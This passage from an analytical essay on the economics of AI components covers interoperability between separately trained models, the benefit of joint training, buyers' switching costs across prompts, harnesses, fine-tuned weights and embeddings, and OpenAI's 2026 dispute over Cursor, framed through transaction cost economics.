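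The specification helped only with what it covered. In one experiment, the packet had to carry four separate facts, each with four possible values, and the specification fixed the format of three. Receivers decoded those three correctly 95% of the time but the fourth only 25.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. The packet still contained the fourth fact, since networks could decode it almost perfectly from their own packets, but each network encoded it differently.

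This is much like the incomplete contracts in Williamson's theory, where trouble arises over whatever the parties did not foresee. The facts in the specification became general, while the omitted one stayed specific to the network that produced it. When a task has four known facts, an engineer can write a longer specification. How to list everything that the middle layers of a large language model represent is far less clear, and Bagheri describes specifying meanings for open-ended pretrained models as an unsolved problem.

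Receivers can also depend on patterns in the packets that the specification doesn't mention. In a retrieval task, the receivers were perfectly accurate with packets from other trained networks, but accuracy fell to 93.75% when Bagheri wrote the packets by hand in the plainest form, a single 1 and the rest zeros. In another task, randomising the part of the packet that the published decoder ignores tripled the receivers' error. Bagheri had not established that these altered packets were valid, so the receivers did not necessarily violate the specification. But a supplier that tested its component only with existing senders could not be sure that it would work with later ones.

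Bagheri also exchanged packets between two image network designs, ResNet and ConvNeXt. The scores below measure how much of the target output the receiver recovered, where 1 is perfect.

| Packets from | Received by ResNets | Received by ConvNeXts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| ConvNeXts | 0.47 | 0.48 |

A ConvNeXt's score fell from 0.48 to 0.36 when it received a ResNet's packet instead of its own, while a ResNet's score rose from 0.39 to 0.47 when it received a ConvNeXt's packet. Bagheri says that the experiment can't separate the quality of the sender's information from the sensitivity of the receiver. The scores fit the first explanation better, because they vary much more with the sender than with the receiver, and each design's packets scored nearly as well when the other design received them. Mai and colleagues similarly found that a weak lower half limited their stitched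 vision models. A shared interface lets a buyer switch suppliers, but it does not make the suppliers equally good.

In a separate test, ten later ConvNeXts and ten earlier ResNets exchanged packets in both directions, and the average loss was within a margin that Bagheri had set in advance. The loss was measured against a calculated ideal packet, not the receiver's own, so the test does not show that a swap is harmless. Bagheri discloses that he amended the test plan after looking at an exploratory pair of models and that he had seen some of the test images in earlier research.

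He is the sole author and an independent researcher, and nobody else has yet built a component to one of his specifications. The networks are very small or work on standard image sets. His comparisons also show that connectors fitted after training can achieve substantial transfer. The experiments show that specifications can work where someone can state the meaning of the representation in advance, but not that a specification could cover the internal signals of a large commercial model.

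### Text as the common interface

Natural language already gives language models an interface that meets many of these requirements. One model can read a sentence that another wrote, even if the two have different makers, designs and tokenizers. The meanings of words are fixed outside any single network, and the makers all train their models on human writing. In Bagheri's terms, the specification existed long before the components, and every maker has a strong reason to conform to it. The sender's maker does not have to reveal any internal representations, and people can read what passes between the models.

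A token of text carries much less information than a representation can. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a representation of 3,072 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 49,152 bits. Most of that capacity may be of no use to the receiver, but *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that turning representations into tokens discards information. For example, a model that considers two answers almost equally likely may write down only one of them.

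Several groups published methods in 2026 that let models exchange internal states instead. Peng and colleagues take the sender's final-layer representations, rotate them to fit the receiver's input space, and place them before the receiver's own input. They calculate the rotation directly, without training. They tested four models from two families on mathematics, programming and question answering, and the method was best or tied for best in 22 of 26 combinations of model and task.

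*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) describes a method that passes the keys and values one model stores while reading a text to another model. The tests mainly used pairs of Qwen3 models of different sizes, though some used a Mistral model as the sender and a Qwen model as the receiver. When the receiver had not read the context itself, sharing these keys and values beat both of the other communication methods in 33 of 36 comparisons. It also improved answers to questions that require combining facts from several documents. But each new pair of models needs its own adapter, so ten models would again need up to 90. The stored keys and values also take up more memory than text, especially for long documents.

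Other work studies when and how models send such messages. *Thought Blocks* (2026) proposes that the sender build the message directly, without first working through a long chain of internal steps, though the last model still answers in text. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) studies models that write by repeatedly revising a partly blank text. If such models can communicate only in words, the second has to wait for the first to finish a sentence, but it may be able to use the first model's internal state earlier.

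These results suggest that using text reduces performance somewhat. But they come from the people who designed the methods, and they mostly involve models from the same family, where translation is easiest. Even there, transfer can fail badly, as Zhang and Xin found with two Pythia models.

Text also limits how much either side can lose in a dispute. Suppose two firms' models are worth 100 together when they exchange internal states and 90 when they exchange text. If one firm demands better terms for access to its internal states, the other can go back to text, with the same partner or a new one of similar quality. The quasi-rent is then at most 10, however much the adapter cost and however badly the internal states fit any other model. Only components that can read and write text by themselves have this protection. A block of layers from the middle of a network can't, so its owner still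 depends on adapters, a shared space or a specification.

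## How much performance does joint training add?

A buyer who can connect separately trained components through an adapter, a shared representation space or plain text has little reason to depend on one partner unless joint training works better. Suppose a jointly trained system is worth 100 to a firm, and the best system it could assemble from separately trained parts is worth 97 after paying for the adapter. The firm should then choose the jointly trained system only if it expects to lose no more than 3 to hold-up.

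The gain from joint training is the performance engineers give up if they never let the components co-adapt. This differs from the stitching penalty, which is the performance a component loses when it is moved after co-adapting. To measure the gain, researchers have to train the same system both jointly and separately, ideally with the same data and the same amount of computation. They can rarely match both. Separate training often takes less computation per example, so the jointly trained system uses either more computation or less data.

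### Language models built from separate experts

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has attention heads and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part with several, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them process each token. Engineers usually train the router and all the experts jointly. If different firms could train experts separately and combine them later, they could trade experts as components.

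Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues at Meta (2024) combined separate and joint training in *Branch-Train-MiX*. They trained three copies of Llama-2 7B separately, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They then combined the feed-forward parts of the copies and of the original model as four experts, averaged the remaining weights, and trained the combined model on all the data. This last stage took 23% of the computation. A comparison model trained jointly throughout scored slightly lower on average (47.3 against 47.9), although it used slightly more computation. The separate copies did not have to synchronise constantly across processors, so they processed more than twice as much text as the comparison model on a similar budget.

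Because the method ends with joint training, its results don't show that experts can work together without that stage. Averaging the predictions of the two most relevant models, without joint training, scored only 43.4, but those models also had 80 billion fewer tokens of training. Freezing the experts during the joint stage left the average score on a smaller set of tests unchanged, so most of the benefit seems to have come from training the router and the averaged attention layers around them. However, those layers are a large part of the model, and training them takes far more compute than training a small adapter.

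Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed the joint stage. Their method is for organisations, such as hospitals, that have useful data but cannot share it:

1. A developer trains a model on public text and gives it to every data owner.
2. Each owner adds a second expert beside the public one and trains it on private data, along with the part of the router that decides when to use it. The public expert and the attention layers stay frozen.
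3. The developer collects the new experts and their router entries and combines them in one model. An optional last step adjusts the router on public text that resembles the private data.

The owners never see each other's experts, but each trains its expert to work with the same frozen component. In tests, the full method scored 47.8 on average, compared with 38.8 for a version without this coordinated training and 36.9 for the public model.

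Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the idea to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems by trial and error. They added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a finished model with 7 billion weights. The table shows average scores from all three studies, which are comparable only within a study because each used its own tests.

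| Study | Separate experts, then combined | Joint training | How the joint version differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | 47.9 | 47.3 | Similar computation, less than half the data |
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | 47.9 | 46.3 | Same data |
| Shi and colleagues | 47.8 | 46.3 | Same computation, half the data |
| Shi and colleagues | 47.8 | 51.5 | Same data, twice the computation |
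| Morrison and colleagues | 49.1 | 50.5 | One ordinary model in place of five experts, retrained on all the data |

Joint training added at most 3.7 points, and it did worse than separate training in three of the five comparisons. In Shi's two comparisons, the result depended on which resource was scarce. A firm with plenty of data and a fixed computing budget would have gained nothing on average from joint training, whereas a firm with little data could have gained 3.7 points by using twice the computation. The separate experts still achieved about three-quarters of that jointly trained model's improvement over the public model. These averages come from tests with only 100 questions per subtask, so the smaller differences may be noise.

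The gap is much larger in coding than in the averages. In Shi's study, the combined experts scored 17.3 on code, compared with 22.2 for the joint model with equal computation and 27.0 for the one with equal data. The code expert scored 22.4 by itself, so it lost some of its skill in the combination. In Morrison's study, the combined experts scored 49.9 on code and the retrained model 59.6, but their averages for the other six categories were almost identical, at about 49 each, so nearly all of the advantage of joint training was in code. Sukhbaatar's model, which had a joint training stage, scored 34.0 on code, compared with 30.7 for the joint model with similar computation, so a short period of joint training may be enough.

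Morrison's comparison also gives each side an advantage. The combined model contains five experts and uses more computation per answer than the single retrained model. But the retrained model required the original checkpoint from before the first model's later training, and all the data, which an outside developer would rarely have.

An expert sometimes can't learn its task unless the shared layers also change, even when the experts don't depend on each other. Morrison and colleagues found that an expert for tool use learned almost nothing while the shared layers stayed frozen, scoring 20.3 compared with 19.6 before training. It had to produce new special tokens, which the frozen layers that read and write tokens could not learn. Letting those layers change raised the score to 46.4. Averaging the different versions of the shared layers when combining the experts caused little or no loss,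 but averaging whole models that had trained separately on large amounts of specialised text produced one that barely worked, with a score of 6.5. Combining such models as experts and then training a router produced a model that scored 46.7, compared with 49.1 for the experts trained beside a common partner. It was better at mathematics and tool use but much worse at code (32.1 against 49.9).

All these experts descend from one starting model, so they are specific to a family, like the components that fitted Kim's shared space. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that upgrading the starting model means retraining every expert. The starting model's owner may therefore have considerable leverage over the experts' owners, unless they can keep using the old version.

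### Image encoders and language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. In the most common design, a small adapter called a projector connects an image encoder to a language model, which writes the answer. Engineers often freeze the encoder and train only the projector, or the projector and the language model. Several recent studies report the effect of training the encoder too.

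Joint training makes little difference for ordinary pictures and diagrams. *Circle-RoPE* (2025) compared training the encoder with freezing it in a model with 3 billion weights, and training it changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.7 points on four tests. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) added small trainable adjustments either to the language model alone or to both the language model and the encoder, and found no statistically significant difference in any case. *Hallucination at a Glance* (2025), which deals with small visual details, first trained the encoder with the language model frozen. Training the two together then raised the average score by a further 1.34 points. In *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026), which tests how well models match pictures to precise descriptions, training the encoder was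 better overall, but freezing it was marginally better on a few benchmarks.

In robotics, joint training makes a large difference. *VLM4VLA* (2026) turned vision-language models into robot controllers and trained three of them with the vision encoder either frozen or trainable. On Simpler, one of its two benchmarks, the models scored between 47 and 55 with a trainable encoder and between 13 and 26 with a frozen one. Freezing the encoder probably hurt because it had learned from pictures very unlike what a robot sees. Freezing the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each token in the language model, had no noticeable effect.

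If the encoder needs to adapt to robot scenes but not to one particular language model, the adapted encoder may be useful to many robot makers. Its value would then be specific to a task, like that of Yosinski's upper layers, and not to a partner. *VLM4VLA* does not test this, because the test would require moving an adapted encoder into another robot model. Either way, a buyer who wants to adapt an encoder needs its weights, or a supplier willing to train it on the buyer's errors, so a service that returns only finished representations would not be enough.

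Developers can also train a model on pictures and text together from the beginning. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models to compare two designs. In late fusion, a separate encoder processes the picture before the language model receives it. In early fusion, one network receives the picture's patches directly. With the same amount of computation, both designs reached about the same prediction error, with early fusion slightly ahead among smaller models. But the researchers trained both designs from scratch, so the late-fusion encoders had no prior training. The result suggests that using a distinct encoder reduces performance little, but the study did not test the effect of obtaining that encoder from another supplier.

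Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, used the same pretrained encoder in every model and varied when the language model began training on pictures. Some models trained on a mixture of text and pictures throughout, while others trained on text alone and then on data with a high proportion of pictures. The total amount of each kind of data was the same. The models trained on pictures from the start were better at predicting text but worse at predicting captions.

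Late fusion's disadvantage on text was about the same at every model size, but its advantage on captions roughly halved each time the number of weights quadrupled. Liew and colleagues also report that lower error on captions did not lead to better scores on vision tests. They therefore favour early joint training for large models, although their largest had only 3.5 billion weights.

They also estimated that a token of plain text reduced the error on captions only about 1.3% as much as a token of captions did. So although reusing a finished language model avoids having to learn language again, in this experiment it did little to speed up learning to describe pictures.

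The pretrained encoder itself gave a considerable head start. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared models that used a pretrained encoder with models trained directly on raw image patches. The two were equally good at text, but at the largest computing budget tested, the models without an encoder needed about 1.6 times as much computation to reach the same error on data that included pictures. The gap narrowed as the budget grew, and the researchers predict that it will close at around 10²² arithmetic operations, about a thousandth of the roughly 10²⁵ they estimate for training a recent flagship model.

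If the prediction holds, the largest developers would have little reason to buy an image encoder, while smaller ones would still save by reusing one. The prediction extrapolates trends well beyond the tested range, and the gap closes much later for captions, screenshots and reading text in images than for science questions. The study also trained the encoder jointly with the language model, so it measures the value of the encoder's earlier training, not of freezing it.

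### Perception and planning in self-driving cars

Self-driving systems traditionally consist of separate modules. Perception finds the road and nearby objects, prediction estimates where the objects will go, and planning chooses the car's path. Each module learns to reduce its own error. Training may therefore penalise a perception module equally for misplacing a parked car behind the vehicle by half a metre and for misplacing a car braking ahead by the same distance, although only the second mistake is likely to cause a crash. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists errors that build up from one module to the next, information lost between modules, and conflicting objectives among the weaknesses of modular systems.

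Joint training addresses the last of these by making the planner's error part of what perception learns from. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives a common form:

total error = perception error + β × planning error

The number β sets how much the planner's mistakes count. When β is zero, perception learns nothing from the planner. Keeping the perception term means the network still has to identify objects, which makes its decisions easier to inspect.

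However, joint training does not automatically change how much information the modules share. *MOJITO* (2026) points out that most existing end-to-end systems still compress sensor data into a small summary and pass it to a separate planner, which cannot go back for more detail. *Perception in Plan* (2025) similarly argues that letting corrections flow through the whole system is not enough, and proposes that possible paths should guide where perception looks. If both papers are right, a self-driving system can have all the drawbacks of dependence between its modules and still miss part of the benefit.

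*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes recent end-to-end systems as successful in closed-loop driving, where the car's own decisions affect what happens next. But their success doesn't show how much joint training contributed, because these systems may also differ from modular ones in design and data. A fair test would train the same perception and planning modules jointly and separately on the same driving data. The arguments above explain why joint training should help in driving, but not by how much.

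### What separate parts offer in return

The gains from joint training must be weighed against the benefits of keeping components separate, such as being able to replace a weak component with a better one. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the language model in a vision-language system with a stronger one and retrained the system. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.5 points on tests of telling similar things apart and by 7.7 points on general questions about images. Replacing the image encoder added 4.5 and 1.2 points, respectively. These gains are mostly larger than those from training a given encoder jointly on ordinary pictures, though the comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ.

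The best encoder can also stay the same when the language model changes. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) connected several frozen encoders to two frozen language models, Llama-1B and Qwen-1.5B, and trained only the small bridge between them. The same encoder performed best with both language models on a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the picture. An encoder whose quality carries over between language models is closer to a general asset than a specific one, although two small language models are limited evidence.

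Separate upgrades also take less training. When Morrison and colleagues replaced their code expert with a newer version, they had to retrain only that expert and the router. The code score rose by 16.5 points, and no other category changed by more than 2. If each field takes one unit of training, and joint retraining has to cover every earlier field again, adding four fields one at a time takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units, compared with 4 for separate experts. For ten fields, the totals are 55 and 10. A joint model that scores a point or two higher may not be worth the extra training, particularly if the developer updates it often.

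Separate training also lets an owner withdraw a component. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news from their combined model, performance fell on news writing but hardly changed on unrelated tasks. Engineers cannot easily remove the influence of one dataset from a jointly trained network.

Faults are also easier to trace in a modular system. If a modular car brakes for no reason, engineers can check whether perception reported an obstacle that wasn't there or the planner reacted badly to a correct report. *Trends in Motion Prediction* says that end-to-end planners remain hard to interpret and verify, which is a serious disadvantage where a regulator or a court may ask why a car crashed. Joint training also brings practical difficulties. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) notes that engineers have to set separate learning rates for an image encoder and a language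 model when the two train together. But it also argues that freezing the encoder limits how well the system can combine pictures and language, since the encoder cannot adapt to the language model.

### Gains by type of component

Training an image encoder jointly with its language model usually adds only a point or two on ordinary pictures, so a buyer would lose little by using a frozen encoder and keeping the freedom to replace it. In a robot, joint training adds much more for the same kind of encoder, but the gain seems to come mainly from adapting to a new kind of scene, which may not tie the encoder to one language model.

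For experts in a language model, the average gain from joint training is small or negative when the experts start from the same model and train beside a common partner. Code is the exception, with joint training ahead by 5 to 10 points in the two studies that had no joint stage for the experts. A firm that sells a coding assistant might reasonably accept more dependence for that advantage, but a firm that needs a general-purpose model probably would not. In Shi's study, experts trained without a common partner barely improved on the public model when combined, but in Morrison's they came fairly close to the experts trained beside one.

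It is unclear how much joint training helps perception and planning modules in cars. None of these comparisons covers a block of layers from the middle of a network, where Yosinski's results suggest joint training matters most. Such a block has no task of its own to train on, so a supplier could not easily build one without the rest of a network or a detailed specification.

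## Are buyers of AI tied to one supplier's components?

Most buyers of AI send text to a finished model, usually on the supplier's own computers, and pay for the text that comes back. The jointly trained components stay together inside the model, so their dependence on each other doesn't burden the buyer. But buyers also write instructions for the model, build software that runs it, train extra weights for it and store its output. Some of these investments lose much more value than others when the buyer changes models.

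### Requests and prompts

Buyers who send requests in ordinary text are the least tied to one supplier. A company that uses one model to summarize contracts can switch to another by opening an account and changing the address and format of its requests. Intermediaries such as OpenRouter, a startup that gives developers access to models from many suppliers, remove even these steps. *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*, a Wall Street Journal report from autumn 2026 carried by the Hindustan Times, describes how the software company Retool moved back and forth between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at the start of the year.

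A prompt contains the instructions that a firm sends with each request, such as the tone to use, the layout of the answer and a few examples of good replies. Engineers revise a prompt until one model follows it well, so some of the wording may only correct that model's habits. A different model will usually still do much of what the firm wants with the same prompt. To recover the rest, engineers test the new model on past cases with known good answers and rewrite the instructions where it fails. Collecting those cases takes a lot of work, but the firm can use them to test any model. A firm that never collected them may find the failures only when customers complain.

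### Agent software

A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent. It sends the model a description of the situation, carries out the action the model chooses, such as opening a file, and returns the result so the model can choose the next action. It also largely determines what information the model has about earlier steps, because the model has no record of them beyond what each request includes.

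The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how much this can affect performance. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, tested the model with two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every supplier's model and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses context management that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction. Despite its name, the Provider Adapter harness contains no trained connector.

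| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The better result cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's setup beat Astra with maximum effort in the standard one by 34 points.

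OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and explained the cause in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

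These results show that a model can perform far better in a harness that suits it. A firm that ran Astra in its own generic harness might get much less out of the model. The results don't show that joint training caused the gap. OpenAI says it trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so Astra may have come to rely on them. But forgetting its own plans after every move would probably handicap any model, however it was trained. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test several suppliers' models with each kind of memory and see whether each model does best with the kind it was trained with. ARC-AGI-3 also rewards memory heavily, so the gap may be much smaller on short tasks.

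The preserved reasoning ties a buyer to OpenAI for the length of a task. Only OpenAI's service can read that reasoning, so a buyer who switches suppliers partway through can pass on only the visible notes and results. The buyer can start the next task with any model.

The code that manages the memory is a longer-lasting investment. OpenAI advises developers to use its Responses API instead of its older Chat Completions API. The Responses API retains reasoning when the developer passes along the identifier of the previous reply. Many other suppliers accept requests in the older format, so a developer who follows OpenAI's advice gains performance but has a little more code to replace when switching suppliers.

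Much of a harness can serve several models. According to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), the software that coordinates coding agents in Cursor now also runs a SpaceX product that supports models from Anthropic and Google and some open-weight models. A capable model may also do part of the adjustment itself. ARC Prize observed Astra writing planners, search programs and small software libraries for particular games in a third harness, which let it run its own code.

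### Fine-tuned weights

Buyers can also train a model further on their own examples. A common, cheap method freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Engineers also call these extra weights adapters, but the weights change how one model behaves and do not translate between two models.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W, which has about 16.8 million weights. Fine-tuning replaces W with W + BA, where B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096. Together, B and A have 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many as W. They are a correction to this particular W. They do not fit a model with layers of another size, and in a separately trained model of the same size they would alter the wrong combinations of numbers.

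A buyer who changes models usually trains new additions on the same examples. The buyer pays for another training run and more testing but keeps the examples, which probably cost more to collect. A buyer who stays with the same supplier may have to do the same, because an upgrade to the underlying model makes the old additions obsolete, as happened to the experts that Morrison and colleagues trained beside a common model.

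If the supplier hosts the fine-tuned model and never hands over the weights added in fine-tuning, the buyer loses them when it leaves. Suppose instead that the buyer fine-tuned a model whose weights anyone may download. The added weights still fit only that model, but any company with suitable computers can run the two together, so the buyer depends on the model but not on a supplier.

### Stored embeddings

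A firm that searches its documents by comparing embeddings has the same backfilling problem as a photo search company. It keeps the documents' embeddings in an index, and a new model's query embeddings can't be meaningfully compared with them because each model has its own coordinate convention. The firm therefore has to rebuild the whole index whenever it changes models. It also has to do this if the supplier withdraws the old model, because it can no longer embed new queries to match the index.

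Stored embeddings are thus more specific to one model than the other investments are, but rebuilding them is often cheap. If a firm has 10 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a supplier charges ten cents per million tokens, re-embedding them costs $1,000. Rewriting and testing a few dozen prompts could easily cost more in salaries. In the quasi-rent formula, U is about zero for the embeddings, but c is small and A is close to V. Rebuilding costs much more for a company with billions of pictures, and a company that has deleted the original documents can't rebuild at all.

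Translating embeddings is one way to avoid rebuilding. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between the embeddings of different text models without knowing which embedding in one collection corresponded to which in the other. Their method sends each model's embeddings through a shared space. It trains the translator so that a second network can't distinguish translated embeddings from the target model's real ones, and so that translating an embedding there and back returns roughly the original. The translations came close to what the target model would have produced for the same texts, even between models with different designs and training data.

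Jha and colleagues were mainly concerned with security, since a thief who steals only the embeddings could translate them into a familiar model's space and infer what the documents were about. A firm changing suppliers normally has an easier problem because it still has its documents. It can run a few thousand of them through the new model, pair the results with the stored embeddings, fit a matrix as Gorbett and Jana did, and multiply the remaining embeddings by that matrix. Translation without pairs is more useful to a firm that no longer has its documents.

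Neither method makes a translated index as good as a new one. Gorbett and Jana's classifiers only had to sort texts into a few groups, but a search system has to choose the best handful from millions of documents, and small errors can change which ones are closest. Translation also can't restore information that the old model left out, so the buyer misses some of the improvement that was a reason for switching. A translated index may work best as a stopgap while the buyer builds a new one.

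### When OpenAI gave notice to Cursor

A buyer whose software works with any model can still lose access to one supplier's models. Cursor is a code editor that uses AI models from several companies. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end its contract with Cursor. It proposed to cut off access on 12 November, giving the longest notice the contract allowed, and said it would not supply future models, including Astra, in the meantime.

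The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before. It said that Twitter had broken a contract after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

Cursor already had substitutes for OpenAI's models. SpaceX said in June that it had been jointly training a model with Cursor for several months (Fortune, 2026), and the two companies released Grok 4.5 on every Cursor plan in July (Constantin, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, 2026). Hours after OpenAI's notice, Anthropic said it would provide more computing capacity for its Claude models in Cursor (Business Today, *OpenAI vs Elon Musk*, 2026).

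Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He had reason to play down the damage, and a share of traffic does not show how difficult the work was or how many customers would have left if they lost those models. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by opening their own accounts with OpenAI. But as IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes, the models would have disappeared from the selection Cursor managed for its users.

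The cutoff never took effect. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. So we can't tell from this case how quickly Cursor could have replaced OpenAI's models, or how much it would have lost by doing so. Its known loss was smaller, since its own selection lacked Astra only until December.

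The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI obtained stronger protections over the use of its models and their outputs, but that neither company disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses by the news site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX wanted to keep popular models in a product that had cost it $60 billion.

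This dispute looks somewhat like hold-up, since OpenAI secured new terms after Cursor had built a service around its models. But OpenAI's stated complaint was about contract violations, not price, and it also risked losing a popular sales channel. The dispute did not depend on whether Cursor's software could run other models. The risk came from the contract and the change of owner, and buyers have little legal protection against it. Constantin notes that the European Union's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a supplier, but not customers whom a supplier leaves.

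IDC expects the episode to push coding tools towards tighter integration between models and harnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding tools, Codex and Claude Code, that compete with Cursor. If model makers increasingly tune their models to their own harnesses, an independent harness could fall behind even if nobody cuts off its access. The ARC-AGI-3 gap gives some reason to expect this, although ARC Prize, an outside organisation, used OpenAI's context management through the ordinary service.

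### How readily buyers switch

Spending records suggest that many firms can change suppliers within months. OpenRouter analysed about 120,000 companies that use Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools. Anthropic's share of their spending on the two fell from three-quarters at the beginning of 2026 to about half in September. Among the 70,000 customers of Ramp, a financial technology company, spending on OpenAI's models overtook that on Anthropic's in mid-September, but Anthropic was narrowly ahead again by the end of that week.

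Some of this movement requires no switching, because firms that use several models side by side can send more work to one of them. The head of Reevo, an AI sales company, told the Wall Street Journal that the company was shifting work from Anthropic to OpenAI both to save money and to avoid relying on one supplier. Retool now mostly uses OpenAI's models and estimates that it spends about 20% less than it would with Anthropic's.

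Retool also had a contractual reason, separate from technical fit. Anthropic announced that it would keep data from users of its Fable 5 model for 30 days, whereas Retool's contracts with its customers generally promised to delete all data. A supplier's terms can therefore rule out a model that would otherwise be easy to adopt.

Neither set of records represents businesses in general. OpenRouter's customers are largely AI startups, and they chose a service that makes switching easy. Ramp's are mostly fast-growing firms that adopt technology quickly. The records also cover spending but not the cost of switching. A hospital with an approved and heavily tested system might take much longer to change models than a startup.

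Firms change harnesses as well. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) describes companies leaving Cursor in July 2026 after it raised prices. Some went to Claude Code, and others adopted open-source harnesses that cut their bills by as much as 97%.

Buyers often have reason to reconsider their supplier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and the middle of 2026, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. These figures count models, so a change of leader may only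 mean that a supplier's new model overtook its older one. They show that good alternatives appear often, but they don't measure whether buyers adopt them.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what a buyer can lose if a supplier raises prices or withdraws. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. The gap is 8 points, similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

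The lag may be longer in practice. The essay *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that some companies host open models badly, which could exaggerate the gap in private tests. On cybersecurity tasks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. A firm that sorts customer emails might not notice a lag of that length, but a firm that defends networks against attackers with newer models might find it unacceptable.

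## Does dependence between parts lead to common ownership?

A firm that buys finished text from a model can usually change suppliers, but a firm whose product contains another company's component, adapted to fit, may lose more by switching. Transaction cost economics, as developed by Williamson and by Klein, Crawford and Alchian, predicts that strong dependence of this kind tends to bring both assets under one owner.

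### From a specific investment to a merger

The argument has five steps, and each depends on a condition that may not hold.

1. One party makes a specific investment. The asset must lose value elsewhere even after its owner has paid to convert it.
2. The investment creates a quasi-rent. The partner can take it only if no other customer would pay nearly as much.
3. The contract leaves gaps. Either the parties failed to foresee some event, or a court could not easily check whether they had kept their promises.
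4. One party uses a gap to demand better terms. It must expect to gain more from this hold-up than it loses in future business.
5. One firm buys the other, or at least buys the asset. Common ownership must cost less than other protections, including the cost of managing a larger firm.

Klein and colleagues' 1978 article suggests that whether publishers own their printing presses depends largely on how quickly they could find another one. Newspaper publishers generally own theirs, because a press that can print tomorrow's edition tonight is hard to replace. Book publishers plan further ahead and can use a press anywhere in the country, so they generally don't own one. Magazine publishers are somewhere in between. They mostly use independent printers, and Klein and colleagues expect them to sign long contracts.

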